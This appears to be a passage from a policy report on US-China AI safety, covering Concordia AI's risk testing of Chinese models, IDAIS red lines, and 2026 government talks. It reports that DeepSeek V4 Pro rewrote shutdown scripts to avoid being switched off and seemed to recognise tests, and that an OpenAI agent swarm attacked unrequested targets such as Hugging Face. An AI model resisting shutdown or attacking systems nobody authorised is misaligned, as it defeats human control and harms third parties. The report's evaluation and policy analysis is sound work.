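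Concordia AI's tests make it hard to dismiss CAISI's finding as American bias. In November 2025, Concordia AI launched a public platform that tracks models from 15 developers in China and elsewhere. It runs the same benchmarks on each model and scores it separately for dangerous capabilities and safety. A risk index combines the two scores, so a model rates as riskier if it can do more harm and has weaker protections. The first version covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

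Concordia AI reported in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* that the highest risk index had risen in all four areas over the previous year, from a 17% increase for chemical risks to 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. DeepSeek's risk index rose and then fell for cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical risks. Tse said that DeepSeek's V3 refused about 11% of one set of harmful biology questions, and that V3.1's refusal rate was near the median for all models. The platform also tested 31 jailbreaking methods, and only the GPT and Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

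Weak protection was therefore common outside two American companies. Labenz argued similarly in 2026 that the other American developers look much closer to the Chinese ones. Anthropic sponsored that episode, but Labenz also cited jailbreaking tests by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American safety research group. Gleave found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to break, Google's and xAI's easier, and Chinese models easier still. Comparing national averages obscures the differences among American companies, though Chinese models still rank last.

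By May 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that safeguards against misuse had improved, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Version 2.0 of its platform, launched on July 19, 2026, scores 47 models and adds harmful manipulation as a fifth area. In August, Concordia AI reported in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may come from changes in the platform, so the old and new figures are not directly comparable.

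Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, the newest test of a DeepSeek model, appeared on November 26, 2026. It compares the model with its April predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The testers ran V4 Pro both with and without guardrails, the additional protections a company can put around a model when it runs the service itself. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work, but it agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings.

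In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It was much safer than its predecessor, but its safety scores dropped by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under jailbreaks that adapted to its defenses. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain for biological risks.

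In tests, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The testers warned that the model often seemed to recognize such tests, so these percentages may not reflect how it behaves elsewhere.

Guardrails matter especially for DeepSeek because people who run its open-weight models themselves can leave them out. The testers also used an online interface, so they didn't measure the effect of retraining the model to remove its protections. The assessment therefore probably understates the risk from determined attackers.

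### Whether Beijing means the same thing by safety

Skeptics doubt that official concern about *anquan* amounts to concern about AI catastrophe. The word means both "safety" and "security", and the party uses it for political stality as well as for accidents and weapons. The standard for registering chatbots begins with content that violates "core socialist values". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes that TC260's new working group on AI safety has a vice-chair from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The safety benchmark that the authorities began building in July 2026 covered problems including data leaks and made-up answers, according to Chen (2026), *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. A government could do all of this without worrying that AI might escape human control.

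Even institutions that do discuss that danger may not consider it urgent. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It evidently takes AI risks seriously but ranks them differently from Tse or Amodei.

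Another objection is that Chinese regulators follow political orders, so their rules could change overnight. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, cites the 2020 share sale of the payments company Ant Group. The securities regulator blocked the sale at the last minute after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized financial regulation. The episode is a reason not to trust an agency's promises, but it also shows that the leadership can restrain a powerful company quickly. Labenz points out that it has already done so in AI, when officials kept companies from launching chatbots for about six months in 2023 while they wrote the rules.

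Open-weight releases are a harder problem for Tse's case, because China could control AI strictly at home and still be careless about what happens abroad. Chinese regulation applies to services, not to the models behind them. Labenz found officials and researchers fairly relaxed about this, partly because they think they could remove a dangerous model from the Chinese internet by pressuring cloud companies. No other government could do the same, so the rest of the world would still face the risk.

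Cooperation advocates reply that critics hold China to a standard that the United States doesn't meet either. The registration system Tse describes requires government approval before launch, and no US federal law requires this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous thresholds. No company it graded, in any country, scored above C- for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. This is a fair answer to people who use China to excuse American inaction, but it doesn't make DeepSeek's models safer.

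The advocates also answer the charge that *anquan* is only about political control. In his opening speech at the July 2026 World AI Conference, Xi called for AI to stay under human control and for safeguards against losing that control to improve faster. Labenz accepts that social control is part of what Xi means but thinks it can't be all of it. The speech is good evidence that concern about losing control of AI has reached the top of the government, but weaker evidence of what Beijing would give up. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September the foreign ministry dismissed American proposals to slow frontier development as "fearmongering".

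Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese leaders came to see climate change as a serious threat in the late 2000s and have since worked to cut emissions, even in industries where energy security gave them no reason to. He thinks AI safety will get similar attention only if Chinese policymakers see it as their own priority instead of a foreign demand. Tse gave a related example. Local officials used to concentrate on economic growth, but after Beijing added environmental targets to their performance reviews, the capital's air improved. If both are right, speeches and standards are an early stage of a slow process, and it is too soon to expect much change in China's AI models.

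A company's voluntary safety measures are better evidence of how much it cares about safety than weak safeguards alone, which may reflect a lack of money, staff or a legal reason to do better. DeepSeek paid an outside group to test V4 Pro and let the group publish an embarrassing result about shutdown scripts. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in autumn 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot AI had curbed its Kimi model's use in cyberattacks. These steps are recent and mostly small, but they go beyond what the chatbot rules require.

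In September 2026 the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged biological weapons and loss of control as risks. Ng's 2024 argument suggests looking next at whether regulators add both to the tests that every public chatbot must pass, which would turn official concern into a requirement.

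## Joint statements and government talks: whether controls and cooperation can go together

IDAIS scientists began asking governments for joint action more than a year before R1. They first met on October 31, 2023, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. According to IDAIS, four people convened the meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI labs, supports the meetings. At most of them, scientists and policy experts talk for two to four days, agree on a statement and present it to officials.

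### What the scientists asked for

The Oxford statement called in general terms for coordinated research and governance to keep uncontrolled frontier development from creating unacceptable risks. The Beijing meeting in March 2024 produced a list of red lines. The signatories wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, along with systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

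In Venice that September, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good" and asked states to treat it as a separate area for cooperation. They wanted international agreements and institutions for AI emergencies, and stronger safety guarantees from developers. They also wanted more money for safety work and for research on verification, so that outsiders could check companies' and states' claims about their systems.

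The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 focused on misalignment, especially AI systems that deceive their developers and might escape control. The scientists asked governments to require safety tests before release and monitoring before and after it. They also called for systems designed to be safe from the start and for red lines that inspectors could verify, with an international body to coordinate the work. A London statement deals with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.

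A red line has little effect until a government enforces it. According to the scientists themselves, developers crossed one of the Beijing red lines within sixteen months. The 2024 Beijing statement would have ruled out systems that can deceive their creators, but the Shanghai statement said that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts to control them.

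Most signatories are academics, but a few work for AI companies. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed the Beijing statement. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic both signed the Venice statement. Anthropic's chief executive called for tighter chip rules a few months later. IDAIS lists no signatory from DeepSeek.

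IDAIS's summaries of the first four statements don't mention export controls or DeepSeek. The Oxford, Beijing and Venice meetings took place before R1, so only the Shanghai scientists could have discussed its release. Leaving out export controls probably makes it easier for people who disagree about them to sign. But the scientists' interest in verification still raises the subject of chips, because inspectors checking a limit on training would probably need to know where the large clusters of AI chips are and what they are used for.

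The statements are weak evidence of what governments will do. The organizers invite the participants, many of whom already worried about these risks, and none of the scientists can make commitments for a government. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines in 2024, but this is the organizers' account, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything. The statements do show that eminent Chinese scientists can publicly warn about losing control of AI, and that experts from both countries can agree on a list of things to prevent, which negotiators would need.

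### Whether talks need a large American lead

Anthropic published *2028* on May 14, 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but argues that the prospects for these talks "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It wants the US to lead by 12 to 24 months by 2028. If the gap is now about six months, American companies would have to make it two to four times as large.

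Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance, trade and other matters. Like Amodei in 2025, it also thinks a close race makes everyone less careful, because companies in both countries rush to release their models and governments hesitate to impose rules that might slow the companies down.

The point about close races is persuasive, but American companies also race one another, and a longer lead over China wouldn't stop them. The argument about leverage has a larger gap. A weaker country will sign a deal only if it expects to be better off, and Anthropic says little about what China would get. In its favorable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and China doesn't match that year's American releases until 2029 or 2030. Chinese officials would have little reason to sign an agreement that preserved that lead.

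In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They still want Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling", or cutting off what China's AI industry needs, to bring about a deal that binds both countries.

Anthropic wants the United States to gain and keep a lead. The kind of threat Goldstein and Salib propose works only if China believes the United States would drop it in return for an agreement, so at least some restrictions would have to be negotiable. Since the United States already restricts chips, it would have to threaten something harsher or offer to relax its current rules.

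Other critics think the controls destroy the trust needed for a deal. The Biden administration was not offering China a joint slowdown when it introduced them, so Beijing has little reason to see them as something Washington would trade away. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes the related argument that American policy moved in 2021 and 2022 from preventing the misuse of advanced AI in general to slowing China in particular. Tse's remark that the controls cause resentment in the Chinese industry supports the same objection.

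An exchange in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* illustrates the suspicion. The columnist told someone at a meeting in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This was one person's remark, but it suggests why a promise of stability might not appeal to a country that expects the agreement to keep it behind.

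Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to the closed group of states at the center of Amodei's plans. He proposes that democracies first coordinate their rules and share chips among themselves, with wider participation coming later. Like cooperation advocates, the institute argues that the gravest dangers would cross the coalition's borders. Amodei could answer that a coalition has to start somewhere, but that answer is weaker if the coalition's first act is to deny chips to the country whose participation matters most.

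The trust objection is much stronger against ambitious agreements than against modest ones. Rival governments can warn each other about accidents, as they can with military hotlines. A limit on training would require much more trust, because each side would have to let the other check that it was complying. China might refuse to admit inspectors from a country that it believes wants to hold it back.

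### Pacing with the controls in place

Amodei's position changed during 2026, but he continued to support chip export controls. In January 2025 he wrote that DeepSeek's releases made these controls "even more existentially important", a line ChinaTalk quoted in its interview with him. In an essay after Anthropic showed what Mythos Preview could do, he listed export controls among the policies he had been asking for, along with transparency laws and better data on AI's effects on work. He wrote that these policies were not enough, but had felt like all that was possible.

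By September, Amodei was asking companies to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet by hijacking huge numbers of computers.

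His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do so whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, the United States and its democratic allies would seek agreements with authoritarian states where they could, while recognizing how hard it is to verify compliance.

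Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in order. This matters because someone who fears a disaster within a year cannot wait for a 12- to 24-month lead in 2028 before talking to China. *2028* never recommended delaying talks, but the September essay gives governments a much stronger reason not to delay them.

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the third step was to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In a footnote, he applauded the White House for agreeing to an AI incident hotline with Beijing. He mainly proposed American legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. He still opposed a pause, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

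Amodei thinks controls and pacing support each other because, as he argued in 2025, a longer lead gives American companies time to spend on safety. Under this plan, though, China would agree to limit its own AI development while the United States kept its limits on China's chips, which is close to the deal Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject.

Lee reports that China's foreign ministry publicly called proposals like Amodei's "fearmongering". After meeting Xi that month, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Amodei's proposal for global pacing therefore had no visible support from either government, but the two countries began negotiating over something smaller.

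### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two countries had reached one narrow agreement on AI before 2026. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, AI was on the agenda, although trade, Taiwan and Iran were the main subjects. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who became the lead American official in the AI talks, said the presidents should discuss the dangers of AI being used as a weapon and of AI running out of control.

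In September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York. China's Commerce Ministry called it the two countries' first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn's *China and the US Held Their First Dialogue on AI*. Bessent said officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI's risks and an emergency hotline, as Sing Tao Daily's *China and the US to Restart AI Safety Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026) reported. The two sides hoped to reach a common understanding of risks including runaway AI agents.

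Xi then visited Washington. At the end of the two-day summit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement, but the White House announced one within hours. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to their published texts, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text uses the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI generally, while the Chinese text uses "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

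Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements about the agreement did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It was also unclear how serious an incident had to be to warrant an alert, and whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face would count. Without a threshold, a government could keep quiet about an embarrassing failure and still claim to have followed the agreement.

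On November 10, Bessent said he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. The plan did not commit either side to slowing AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi had promoted cooperation on AI the day before (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

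The next day, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers much more than the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. A human who approved every strike after a few seconds' glance at an AI system's recommendation would arguably satisfy it. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

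It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. The two governments had promised the next exchange "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text, but press accounts of the Shenzhen summit cover only the presidents' meeting and Bessent's summary of it. The governments may count that meeting as the promised exchange. It is also unclear from these accounts whether experts compared testing methods or whether the incident channel is working.

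### Why coexistence doesn't prove that controls helped

The United States restricted China's access to AI chips throughout this period. The Lima agreement came two years after the first broad controls, and the September dialogue took place while the most advanced Nvidia chips were still off limits to China. The Commerce Department announced its curbs on rented chips days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi went ahead with the meeting and kept calling for cooperation. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the trust objection, that China will not discuss AI safety with a country that denies it chips.

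It is much weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim that an American lead makes talks more productive. Supporting that claim would require knowing what China would have agreed to if controls had been looser or the American lead smaller. China had other reasons to talk. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Michelle Ng, 2026) lists the other results of the May and September summits, including a framework for tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce to January 10, 2027. Beijing may have accepted the AI dialogue partly to protect that truce. The attack on Hugging Face may also have worried both governments, and an agreement to exchange views required little of either.

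The United States had also loosened its controls in one respect. By September, it had been willing for months to license the H200, a chip it had previously refused to sell to China. The timing fits two explanations of the September agreement. A cooperation advocate could credit this concession, while an export-control advocate could credit the restrictions that remained.

An explicit trade would be a clearer test. If China offered a costly safety commitment in return for chips or rented compute, that would suggest that controls provide leverage. If it left the AI talks after the United States tightened the rules, the objection that controls damage trust would look stronger. Neither had happened publicly by early December, although analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip curbs would strain relations. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in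 Miami in mid-December.

Bessent's own remarks suggest the H200 would be a poor bargaining tool. AsiaOne quotes him describing a "paucity of orders" from China, which was trying to build its own chips. Washington cannot get much in return for a chip that Beijing doesn't want its companies to buy. Rented American compute may be more useful, since Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly relied on it to train their main models. But export-control advocates who want a lasting lead would be reluctant to offer it.

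None of the three agreements requires either country to delay a model, admit inspectors or give up a capability. In 2024, IDAIS asked for emergency arrangements, and the incident channel is a small step toward them, but the governments have not adopted the scientists' verified red lines. The two camps disagree most about how to get China to accept such limits, and no government has yet tried to negotiate them.
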